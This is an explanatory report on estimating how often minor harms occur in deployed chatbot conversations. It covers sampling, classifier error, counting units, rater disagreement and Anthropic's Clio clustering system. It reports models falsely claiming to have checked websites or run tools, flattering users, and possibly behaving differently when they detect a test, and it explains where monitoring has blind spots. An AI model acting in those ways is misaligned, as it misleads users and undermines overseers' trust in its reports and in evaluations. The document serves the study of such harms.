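# Measuring how often rare, minor harms occur in deployed AI traffic

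## What is counted, and why minor harms are hard to count

Companies that run AI chatbots keep logs of their conversations, a small share of which contain minor harms. For example, an assistant may agree with a mistake to please the user, or claim to have looked something up when it didn't. The prevalence of a harm is the share of conversations (or of messages, or of users) in which it occurs. Estimating prevalence mostly means sampling the logs and judging whether each sampled conversation contains the harm. Both steps become difficult when the harm is rare and minor.

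Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a museum opens on Mondays. The chatbot replies that it has checked the museum's website and that the museum opens at ten. It never checked the website, and on Monday the user finds the museum closed. The user has wasted a bus ride and may well blame the museum rather than the chatbot, which makes it hard to find out how often this happens.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI counted something close to minor harms. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they tracked twenty kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. One category, "lying about tools", covers replies that misstate what a tool returned or invent a result that no tool produced. Automated raters found this in 206.8 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 in March 2026, or about one in 480. They found "calculator hacking", in which the model uses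 its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had run a search, in 35.2 of every 100,000. A user would not notice calculator hacking and might still get the right answer. The team validated the raters but acknowledges that they may be imperfect, so both figures contain some error.

### Who holds the logs

Deployed traffic means the real conversations and tasks that users run on a released AI system, as opposed to tests. The developer holds the logs, and outsiders generally cannot read them. Privacy concerns usually prevent laboratories from sharing users' conversations with academics or safety organisations (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*). The most informative evidence about a model's behaviour is therefore often available only to the company that built it.

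Even a developer studies only part of its traffic. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. They left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and everything from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with attached files. Their figure of one reply in 480 therefore describes typed questions in personal accounts fairly well, but is a poor guide to what happens when an office worker uploads a contract and asks for a summary.

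Outsiders can instead use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised transcripts. The data are old and the conversations are short. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about 67% had two user messages or fewer, and 3% were a single greeting. When they had newer OpenAI models write fresh final replies to these conversations, the misbehaviour rates came within a factor of about three of the real ones on average. The predictions were much worse for the group of faults most closely connected with tools and multi-step tasks, which includes false claims about tools, so the public data are weakest on the faults that matter most to the museum question.

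### Prevalence, samples and classifiers

Prevalence is a fraction:

prevalence = units that contain the harm ÷ all units examined

The unit counted can be a message, a conversation or a user over some period, and the choice can change the measured frequency a good deal. Severity is a separate quantity that describes how bad one occurrence of the harm is for the person affected. A low-severity harm is small each time it happens and usually goes unreported.

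Nobody can examine every conversation on a large service, so analysts take a random sample, in which each unit has the same chance of selection. The share of harmful units in the sample estimates the share in the traffic it was drawn from, with a calculable uncertainty. The estimate covers only traffic that could have entered the sample. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) used a 0.1% sample of users with recently created accounts and sorted their messages into 53 categories of use. It excluded users who were under 18, had been banned by OpenAI, or sent nothing for 28 days after signing up. Those exclusions are reasonable in a study of adoption, but a study of harm that used them would miss anything that mainly affects teenagers.

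A classifier, an automated rater that assigns each item a label, did the sorting in that study. In the study of harms, the classifier is now usually a language model that follows written instructions to judge whether a harm is present in a conversation. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5, with separate instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and had it judge only the last reply in each conversation. For faults such as invented facts, they also showed it the private reasoning of the model being judged, because they counted a claim as an invented fact only if the reasoning showed that the model was presenting as true something it had indicated was not.

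Classifiers make mistakes in both directions. The table shows an invented case: 1,000 conversations, of which 100 contain the harm.

| | Harm present | Harm absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Classifier does not flag it | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful conversations that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. The remaining 5% is the false-positive rate. Both measures divide by column totals in the table, so calculating them requires conversations whose true status someone has already determined.

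The rows give two more measures. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that contain the harm, 80 of 125, or 64%. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged conversations that contain the harm, 20 of 875, or about 2.3%. An analyst can estimate both by having people reread some flagged and some unflagged conversations.

On a real service, the analyst starts with only the right-hand column. The classifier flagged 125 of 1,000 conversations, which suggests a prevalence of 12.5%, when the true figure is 10%. That error is tolerable, but 10% is far above the rates that Williams and colleagues report. If the harm occurred in one conversation in 10,000, nearly every flag from this classifier would be a false alarm.

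### Why the usual channels miss minor harms

Counting complaints misses the faults that users don't notice. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 WildChat interactions and found that in 79% of the cases where the AI failed, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. One of the eight patterns they describe is the "confidence trap". In the definition reprinted in *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), this is incorrect information, presented with unwarranted certainty, which the user accepts without challenge. The museum visitor's case is an example. When Potts and Sudhof had present-day models answer the same users, failures became much less frequent, but the great majority of those that remained were still invisible. Their "failure" is broader than harm, and their count could easily have missed errors that left no trace in the transcript.

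Users who do notice a minor harm seldom report it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used an in-house coding assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. Over nine weeks, the developers pressed a button on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers then had a language model judge the tone of what developers typed next, which gave a signal, mostly negative, in about 8% of turns. This method covers far more turns, but it still measures what the user thinks of the answer. As Nam and colleagues acknowledge, a developer can be content with an answer that is plausible and subtly wrong. *Feedback by Design* (2026) also found through interviews that people often struggled to put into words what was wrong with a reply, and that some rarely gave feedback at all.

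An analyst can't estimate how common faults are by scaling up all complaints by a single factor, because some faults are more likely than others to produce a complaint. Suppose two faults each occur 1,000 times a day. The first breaks the user's program at once, and 5% of those affected complain. The second is a wrong date that hardly anyone checks, and 0.1% complain. The company receives 50 complaints a day about the first fault and one about the second, although the two are equally common.

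This problem is worse in public incident databases, where an entry exists only because somebody noticed a failure and thought it worth recording. This favours striking cases. *LLM Harms*, a review of 200 studies by Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), reports that such databases had indexed just over a thousand failures by mid-2025. Williams and colleagues sampled roughly 700,000 conversations from two weeks of ChatGPT traffic. At the rate they measured, that many replies would contain more than 1,400 false claims about tools, and probably nobody would report any one of them. Incident databases also leave out the conversations in which nothing went wrong, so no one can calculate a rate from their entries. Chen and colleagues therefore mention proposals to pair incident counts with population-level measures such as user surveys and aggregate error rates.

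Tests before release have a denominator, but it is the wrong one for estimating how often harms occur in ordinary use, because developers fill the tests with difficult prompts. They do this because they learn little from a test that the model always passes. One of OpenAI's test sets consists of real prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21.0% of its harassment prompts, while Williams and colleagues found harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies in ordinary use, which is about 330 times lower. For violent content, the rate in ordinary use was more than 1,200 times lower. For non-violent wrongdoing, the model failed on 0.0% of the test prompts but produced 11.4 cases per 100,000 replies in real traffic. These harms are more serious than a false claim about a website, but they show that no fixed factor converts a test score into a prevalence.

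Scores on the hard prompts can even move in the opposite direction from the rate in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe answers to the hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Over 27 such comparisons, the scores predicted the direction of change correctly in 16, not much better than chance. OpenAI had already warned in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which dealt with severe cases (mental-health emergencies), that error rates on the tests it used there "are not representative of average production traffic".

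A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled only 5.38% of the real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests. Hard prompts are still useful because they show developers where a model fails, but developers need the logs to measure how often it fails for ordinary users.

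### From a rate to a count

A rate that looks negligible can still mean many cases. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, and a service handles 100 million conversations a day, then

100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000 cases a day.

The volume is a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic, but it is plausible. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025, and one conversation a week from each of them comes to 100 million a day. At the same rate of harm, a reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations every day would expect to find one case in about 100 days.

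Ten thousand cases a day does not by itself show that the total harm is large. If each case wastes two minutes, the daily loss is about 330 hours, spread over 10,000 people who mostly forget about it. A single piece of medical advice that kills someone is plainly worse, but there is no agreed way to weigh the two harms on a common scale. Chen and colleagues describe a tension between severe but infrequent failures and mild but ubiquitous ones, and warn against neglecting either. They also point out that mild harms may have a combined effect greater than the sum of the individual harms. One slightly biased answer matters little, but millions of them every day could entrench a bias across a society. Judging the total harm therefore requires an estimate of severity as well as prevalence.

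Published estimates come from three kinds of work. The first is privacy-preserving usage analysis, in which software summarises and groups conversations so that staff see only aggregates. OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming used this approach on 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations to study what people do with the product. The second is classification of sampled conversations, in which an automated rater checks each conversation against the definition of a harm. This method produced the figure of one reply in 480. The third is developers' own reports, which publish selected results. For example, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) uses sampled messages from personal accounts to break down ChatGPT use by topic, region and age, but gives no rate for any harm.

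## What counts as one case

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week, and about 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are severe conditions rather than minor harms, but the figures show how much a rate depends on what the analyst counts. The analyst has to choose a unit, decide whether to count the user's condition or the model's reply, set a minimum severity, and decide whether to count only cases where harm actually happened.

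### Messages, conversations or users

OpenAI published each estimate in two units.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs) | 0.01% (possible signs) |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% (potentially heightened) | 0.03% (potentially heightened) |

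The user figures are higher because one worrying message can be enough to put a user in the count, while that person's other messages, about recipes or homework, dilute the message figure. If a flagged user is anyone who sends at least one flagged message in the week, then

share of messages = share of users × (flagged messages per flagged user ÷ messages per average user).

For psychosis or mania, the ratio of the two published figures is one to seven. If the average user sent 21 messages a week (an invented number), a flagged user would send three flagged messages on average.

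The same calculation doesn't work for suicide because the two figures are defined differently. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and ideation (thoughts of suicide without a plan). The broader definition raises the message figure by an unknown amount, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages comes from counting users rather than messages. They also can't add the three user figures to get the share of users in any kind of distress, because some users fall into more than one category, as OpenAI notes.

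The choice of unit matters just as much when counting bad replies. Suppose 100 users each have five conversations a week, with four replies in each, and ten of the 2,000 replies contain harmful flattery.

| Who receives the ten replies | Share of replies | Share of conversations | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, in three conversations | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Ten users, one reply each | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

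A developer can count replies to learn how often a model goes wrong, but has to count users to learn how many people are affected. The reply rate is a poor guide to the number of users affected because faults tend to cluster within conversations. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched 705 conversations from a study of people whose chats showed signs of delusion. They looked for eight kinds of reply that could contribute to psychological harm, such as a claim to have emotions or a plea for the user to stay. Once a reply had one of these faults, the next reply was about 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as the average reply to have it too, depending on the fault. Faults may cluster less in ordinary traffic than in this group's conversations.

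A rate per user also needs a time period. The monthly rate will be close to the weekly one if the same people show signs of distress every week, but it could be nearly four times as high if different people do so each week.

### The user's state or the model's reply

All six of OpenAI's figures describe users, so they would be the same even if ChatGPT had answered every flagged message perfectly. They also don't show whether ChatGPT had anything to do with the distress, since many people are already unwell when they open the app. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied the percentages to 800 million weekly users and arrived at 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania. The multiplication is correct, but OpenAI had written "possible signs", and the article dropped the word "possible".

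OpenAI made a separate claim about replies. It estimated that an update to its default model had made replies that fell short of its desired behaviour 65% to 80% less frequent. The reduction was 65% for mental-health emergencies, 65% for self-harm and suicide, and about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI did not publish how often such replies occurred in real traffic before or after the update, and without one of those rates a reduction can't be turned into a prevalence. The missing step is

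prevalence of bad replies = share of messages that show signs of distress × share of those messages that get a bad reply.

For psychosis or mania, the first factor is 0.01%, or ten messages in 100,000. The second is unknown. If ChatGPT used to answer 40% of these messages badly, a 65% reduction brings that down to 14%, which is 1.4 bad replies per 100,000 messages. If it used to answer 2% badly, the same reduction leaves 0.7%, or 0.07 per 100,000. Both results fit OpenAI's claim, though one is twenty times the other. The calculation also assumes that the "challenging conversations" behind the 65% are the ones counted in the 0.01%, which OpenAI doesn't say.

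OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives absolute rates, but only from tests. On the mental-health test, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% for the 15 August version to 92.6% for the 3 October version. Failures therefore fell by 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%, compared with a 65% reduction in real traffic. Like OpenAI's other hard test sets, this one can't supply the missing base rate. Clinicians also compared replies for OpenAI and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than with GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o is an older model, that result can't be compared with the other reductions.

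The same gap appears with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which is much closer to the minor harms at issue here. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in an early trial on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paying users. These figures come from a random sample of replies, so OpenAI must have had the underlying rates, but it published only the reductions. For free users, the rate could have fallen from one reply in ten to about one in 32, which a user would notice, or from one in 1,000 to about one in 3,200, which a user probably wouldn't.

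Akpinar and colleagues count only what the model does, because the log records the reply but not the user's state of mind, and because developers can change the reply. But some harms lie partly in how people use the model. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could weaken users' judgement or their grasp of the facts. Under its rules, a user who keeps pressing for verdicts on small matters, such as which of two cars to buy, can count as a mild case even when the AI responds well, so a count of bad replies would miss that conversation.

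The difference also matters for checking progress. Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new data within a year to show whether its changes had made the harms less prevalent. Updated user figures wouldn't be enough, because better replies might not change the number of distressed users. That number could even rise if more people brought their troubles to ChatGPT after hearing that it now handled such conversations well.

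### Where mild harm begins

Severe cases usually contain something a rater can point to. Sharma and colleagues grade conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and they use the top grade if, for example, the AI confirms a delusion as fact. The line between none and mild depends on vaguer judgements. An acceptable reply acknowledges uncertainty "appropriately", while a mildly distorting one leaves out "important context". Two careful raters could easily disagree about how much context an answer to a question about vitamins needs.

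Far more replies usually fall near the line between harmless and mildly harmful than near the line between mild and severe. Suppose a rater reads 10,000 replies and finds 9,000 harmless, 600 doubtful, 390 mildly harmful and ten severe, three of which might be a grade lower. She will report 400 harmful replies if she leaves out the doubtful ones and 1,000 if she includes them, while her count of severe replies can only range from seven to ten.

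*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used a language model to grade how chatbots handled suicide risk. Of its 450 ratings, 21.8% were "High Potential for Harm" and 36.0% were "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", the most common grade. The share of poor ratings is therefore 21.8% or 57.8%, depending on whether the milder grade counts.

Changing the cut-off can also change how much better a new model looks. OpenAI checked the facts in GPT-5's answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT use. The share of claims that were wrong, whether the error was minor or major, was 26% lower than GPT-4o's. The share of replies with at least one major error was 44% lower. Because the second measure also counts replies instead of claims, the effect of the cut-off can't be separated from the effect of the unit. Even on questions of fact, human checkers agreed with the automated grader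 only 75% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader was better than the humans at finding errors.

Judgements about good and bad replies are harder still. OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies in serious mental-health conversations were desirable, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. To see what this does to a count, suppose two clinicians read 1,000 replies and agree on 740 of them. They both reject 100 and both accept 640. The other 260 might divide in either of these ways:

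| How the 260 disagreements fall | First clinician rejects | Second clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 230 | 230 |
| First clinician always stricter | 360 | 100 |

In the top row, the two clinicians reject the same number of replies, but each rejects fewer than half of the replies that the other rejects. In the bottom row, one clinician finds a problem in 36% of replies and the other in 10%. The agreement rate is 74% in both rows. Anyone who reports a single figure must also decide whether a reply counts as a case when either clinician rejects it or only when both do. In each row, the count is 360 under the first rule and 100 under the second.

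Some of the agreement may also be due to chance. If two clinicians each rejected 15% of the replies at random, they would agree about 74.5% of the time (0.15² + 0.85²), mostly by accepting the same ones. OpenAI calls the reliability of its clinicians' ratings "fair" but doesn't say what share of replies they rejected, so readers can't work out how far the 71% to 77% agreement is above chance.

Training the raters together may not remove the problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then scored 360 AI replies to invented patients on eight qualities, using a detailed five-point scale. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a measure where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 is poor. It was lowest for how clearly a reply stated the limits of what an AI can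 do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, while another gave only scores of 3, 4 and 5. If a score of 2 or less counted as a fault, the first psychiatrist would find it in at least 92% of replies and the second in none.

In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said she wanted each reply to remind the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Her colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy. Both positions are reasonable, and adding more raters wouldn't reconcile them. An average of their scores would reflect a standard neither holds. A developer has to pick one rule and publish it with the count.

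This study also gives some reason to doubt that severe cases are easier to count. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies to people with suicidal thoughts than about replies to people with ADHD. But in those cases the user's condition was severe, not necessarily the reply, and a psychiatrist can be sure that someone is in crisis and still be unsure how directive the reply should have been. Severe cases are probably much easier to identify when the reply is grossly wrong than when the situation is grave but the reply is only debatable.

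Other studies have found higher agreement among raters. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* reports a reliability of 0.76 when the model was added to the clinicians as an extra rater, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports "substantial agreement" among human raters who applied set criteria to replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Those raters were not specialists, which may have helped, since they had no clinical philosophy of their own that could conflict with the criteria. The studies used different cases and methods, so their results are only roughly comparable. High agreement also shows only that people can apply a rule consistently, and the rule may still miss the harm.

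### Harm that could follow and harm that did

Harm potential means features of a conversation that could lead to harm, whether or not harm followed. Actualised harm is harm that visibly happened. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes what the patient believes about their own health. This influence always creates a potential for harm, but whether harm follows depends on how the doctor uses it.

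They mainly measured potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what users truly value or what they did afterwards. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user writing that they can't believe they listened to the AI, or taking a real-world step based on a false belief. Most people who regret taking advice have no reason to return to the chat and say so. If the classifier raises few false alarms, a count of visible harm is therefore best treated as a minimum, but a count of potential harm includes many conversations that harmed nobody.

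There is a further gap for minor harms, because Sharma and colleagues searched for actualised harm only in conversations they had already graded as moderate or severe in potential. That was sensible for their purpose, but their count leaves out mild cases that users regretted.

Akpinar and colleagues count flagged replies and do not claim to count harm. They don't treat a single flag as evidence that anyone was hurt, because an affectionate phrase may be harmless in one reply but worrying as part of a pattern. In a random sample of English WildChat conversations, their preferred detector flagged 1.5% of replies. That figure is the share of replies flagged for a behaviour, not the share of users harmed. It is also an uncertain estimate of the behaviour, since a simpler detector using the same definitions flagged 3.2%.

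For minor harms, it is usually more practical to count potential harm than actual harm, because the damage happens outside the chat. To estimate actual harm from potential harm, an analyst would need to know what share of these conversations lead to harm. Akpinar and colleagues call establishing that link the most important task for future work. It would require following up with users rather than reading more logs.

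### Three hard cases

Consider three invented conversations, each with ten replies from the chatbot.

In one conversation, a woman describes her plan to open a café on a street where two cafés have just closed. The chatbot calls the plan brilliant and doesn't mention the closures. The fault is the model's and lies in a single reply, but its severity is less clear. Sharma and colleagues exclude bad advice on subjective matters such as career choices, so a rater who took "brilliant" as an opinion would record nothing. A rater who thought the reply hid a fact about the street could grade it mild. The grade could rise to moderate if she was staking a large part of her savings, because the rules treat a financial decision as high-stakes above $10,000 or a fifth of a person's assets. The potential for harm exists from the moment she reads the reply, but the log won't show it if the café fails two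 years later.

In another example, a man asks the chatbot to write an apology to his brother and sends it unchanged. That evening he tells the chatbot in the same chat that it didn't sound like him and he wishes he had written it himself. The draft was polite and did what he asked, so a count of faulty replies would probably leave it out. A count of users who hand over personal decisions would include it, and Sharma and colleagues could grade it moderate because the chatbot wrote an entire personal message with little input from him. His regret makes the harm visible, but only to someone who reads the whole conversation. Williams and colleagues' method of rating only the last reply would cover the chatbot's response to the regret, not the apology. If he had complained in a new chat, neither conversation would have contained the full story. This problem is much greater for harms that build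 up over many sessions.

In the last example, a user reading about a painter asks when she was born. The chatbot confidently gives a year that is off by two, but the user never thinks about it again and no harm follows. OpenAI would include this as a minor error in its count of wrong claims, but would leave it out of its count of replies with a major error. Sharma and colleagues exclude slips such as wrong calculations but treat fabricated information as severe, so a rater would have to decide whether the wrong birth year is a slip or a fabrication.

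Four plausible counting rules give these results:

| Counting rule | Café | Apology | Birth year | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any faulty reply | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Seriously faulty replies only | If she stakes a large sum | No | No | 0 or 1 |
| User hands over a personal decision or message | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Harm visible in the conversation | No | Yes | No | 1 |

Under the widest rule for replies, there is a case in two of the three conversations, or in two of the 30 replies. No conversation counts under every rule. An analyst studying flattery would want the café included and might not care about the apology, while one studying dependence on AI would want the reverse.

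Rules also change over time. OpenAI cautions that its estimates "may change materially" as it refines its taxonomies (written guides to what counts) and methods and as user behavior changes, and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. If a company dropped minor factual errors from its definition, its reported error rate would fall without any improvement in the model. An analyst can detect this by rating an old sample again under the new rules, with the same classifier, and comparing the two results, but only if the company still has the old conversations.

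## Analysing usage without reading conversations

Re-rating an old sample means rereading conversations in which people may have discussed their illnesses, debts or employers. Developers have therefore looked for ways to study usage without having their staff read the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) describes an early and well-documented method from Anthropic, in which Claude reads the conversations and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them.

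### How Clio works

Clio starts by recording several attributes of each conversation, called facets. Ordinary code counts the messages. For attributes that require reading, such as what the user wants, a small, cheap version of Claude answers a fixed question in at most two sentences. It is instructed to leave out phone numbers and all proper nouns, including names and places. In one example from the public WildChat collection, a player of a Roblox game asks why his crew would want ranked matches while the top crews are online. He asks for a reason that isn't generic, and mocks the answer he expects by typing "skill improvement" in alternating capitals. Claude's summary includes his request for reasons "beyond just generic skill improvement" but leaves out the mockery.

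An embedding model then turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, treats each list as a point and sorts the points into clusters. It places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because knowing it would help abusers work out how much coordinated activity could go unnoticed. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.

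A larger version of Claude names and describes each remaining cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside, and writes a description that fits only those inside, again without private details. The Roblox question went into the cluster "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings". Finally, another prompted model rates each description for privacy, and Clio removes those that fail.

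Because a run can produce thousands of clusters, Clio also builds a hierarchy. It gathers similar clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match their contents. Clio repeats this until the top level is short enough to browse, on a map or as a tree. The Roblox question falls under the top-level category "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment". Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, nearly all of it for the first step.

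### How Anthropic tested it

Staff read 200 conversations alongside Claude's summaries. They judged 93% of the summaries accurate for randomly chosen conversations and 98% for conversations that safety software had flagged. Most errors were in long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. The reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

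In a test of the whole system, Claude generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio summarised and clustered them without using the topic labels, then matched each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It placed 94% of the conversations under the right topic, against 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful or unethical subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness about such subjects explains part of the drop, and that some of the 18 subjects overlapped.

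These results are good evidence that Clio can sort common topics, but much weaker evidence that it can sort rare ones, because the average topic in the main test made up 5% of the data. A topic found in one conversation in 10,000 would have appeared about twice. The test also measured whether Clio recognised what a conversation was about, not whether it could tell a good reply from a bad one. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns readers not to cite the 2024 accuracy figures for clusters that describe Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, because nobody had validated those. That warning would apply to clusters about flattery or false claims about tools, since both describe the model's behaviour.

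The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. An automated auditor scored the text at each stage of the system from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and counted scores of 1 and 2 as private. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information by this standard, as did about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor, itself a prompted model, was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. However, the team made the private examples by inserting fictional details into clean descriptions, so this result mainly shows that the auditor notices details of that kind.

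### What has changed since 2024

Anthropic first applied Clio to a million conversations to find out what people use Claude for. It later analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, to study how people with different levels of expertise direct the agent. Sharma and colleagues used Clio in their study of conversations that could weaken users' judgement.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a pilot that opened the system, now renamed Anthropic Insights, to outside researchers. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic ran the analyses and gave the researchers only cluster descriptions and counts.

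The pilot showed that results depend heavily on how a researcher words the question, which matters for any estimate of harm. Errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations, so the groups tried out their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic removed one facet from the Oxford results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

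METR found a partial way around the problem. Its study relied on Claude's estimates of how long a task would have taken without AI, so it compared such estimates with developers' known completion times from an earlier study and found that the two were correlated. A similar check for flattery would need conversations that people had already rated, from users who had agreed to let researchers read them.

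### Finding a pattern and measuring it

Clio can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for, and it can also estimate how often an already defined pattern occurs.

Clustering can find problems that the analyst hasn't specified in advance. In 2024, for example, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they showed a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Clio also showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful, an error few analysts would have thought to test for.

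To measure a defined pattern, the analyst uses Claude as a classifier and gives it a question with fixed answers, such as "Does the assistant claim to have used a tool that it did not use?" OpenAI's study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations worked in roughly this way. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that the study used five classifiers to sort the conversations into predefined labels. This method can count only the kinds of fault that someone has defined in advance.

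Anthropic advises against using the size of a cluster to estimate prevalence. For example, if Clio reports a cluster called "Flatter users about business plans" with 0.4% of conversations, that figure should not be read as the rate of such flattery. Anthropic writes that cluster names "cannot be used to make strong claims about the prevalence of different harms", and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead.

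The boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and small differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one behaviour across several clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet and then for an opinion on a poem, and Claude flatters the poem, the conversation may be placed in a cluster about spreadsheets that doesn't show the flattery.

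The descriptions also tend to exaggerate. The naming prompts tell Claude not to hesitate to describe harmful subjects, and the prompts for the higher levels add a slight preference for categories that clearly describe harm. This helps safety staff look for abuse, but Anthropic found that ordinary agreement with a user could be labelled "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer given without hedging could be labelled "overconfidence".

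Open questions can inflate the count even more. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 conversations contain flattery. If the question is "How did the assistant flatter the user?", Claude will probably find something to mention in all 1,000, so every conversation will end up in a cluster about flattery. Anthropic recommends offering "nothing notable" as an explicit answer, or using a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations before clustering them. Clio's built-in screener can do this filtering. It takes little compute, applies one yes-or-no question to each conversation, and keeps only those that get a yes.

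An analyst can use clusters to discover a fault, define it, and then use a classifier to count it in a random sample. The count still needs its own validation, because Claude can judge wrongly even when limited to fixed answers.

### Why the safeguards hide rare patterns

Minimum cluster sizes raise the detection limit, which is the lowest prevalence that a method can distinguish from zero. Anthropic says the minimum exists to avoid exposing low-frequency topics, which might be specific to individuals. The same rule hides low-frequency faults, because it applies to every small cluster, whether the cluster concerns a rare illness or a rare kind of bad reply.

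If a cluster appears only when it contains at least k users, and a share p of users is affected, then

sampled users needed ≈ k ÷ p.

Suppose the minimum is k = 100 users and the pattern occurs in p = 1 in 10,000 users. A sample of 100 ÷ 0.0001 = 1,000,000 users gives the analyst only about an even chance of reaching the minimum, and a 95% chance takes about 1.17 million. Without a minimum, the analyst would expect to find one case in every 10,000 users. A k of 100 is realistic, since Annamalai and colleagues note that OpenAI publishes only results aggregated over 100 users.

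At the rates Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT, a sample of 250,000 users, with one reply from each, would contain about 517 false claims about tools and 88 cases of calculator hacking. If a cluster needs at least 100 cases, the false claims could appear as a cluster but calculator hacking could not.

Even this assumes that every case reaches the same cluster, but summaries often drop the detail that makes a reply harmful. If Clio had Claude summarise what the museum visitor wanted, the summary would be something like "The user asked about a museum's opening hours", which omits the false claim to have checked the website. Asking about the assistant's conduct would work better, but Claude would still have to notice the fault and mention it. The next table continues the example with invented figures for the cases lost.

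| What happens to the cases | Sampled users needed |
|---|---|
| All reach one cluster | 1 million |
| One summary in five mentions the fault | 5 million |
| One in five mentions it, and half of those reach the same cluster | 10 million |

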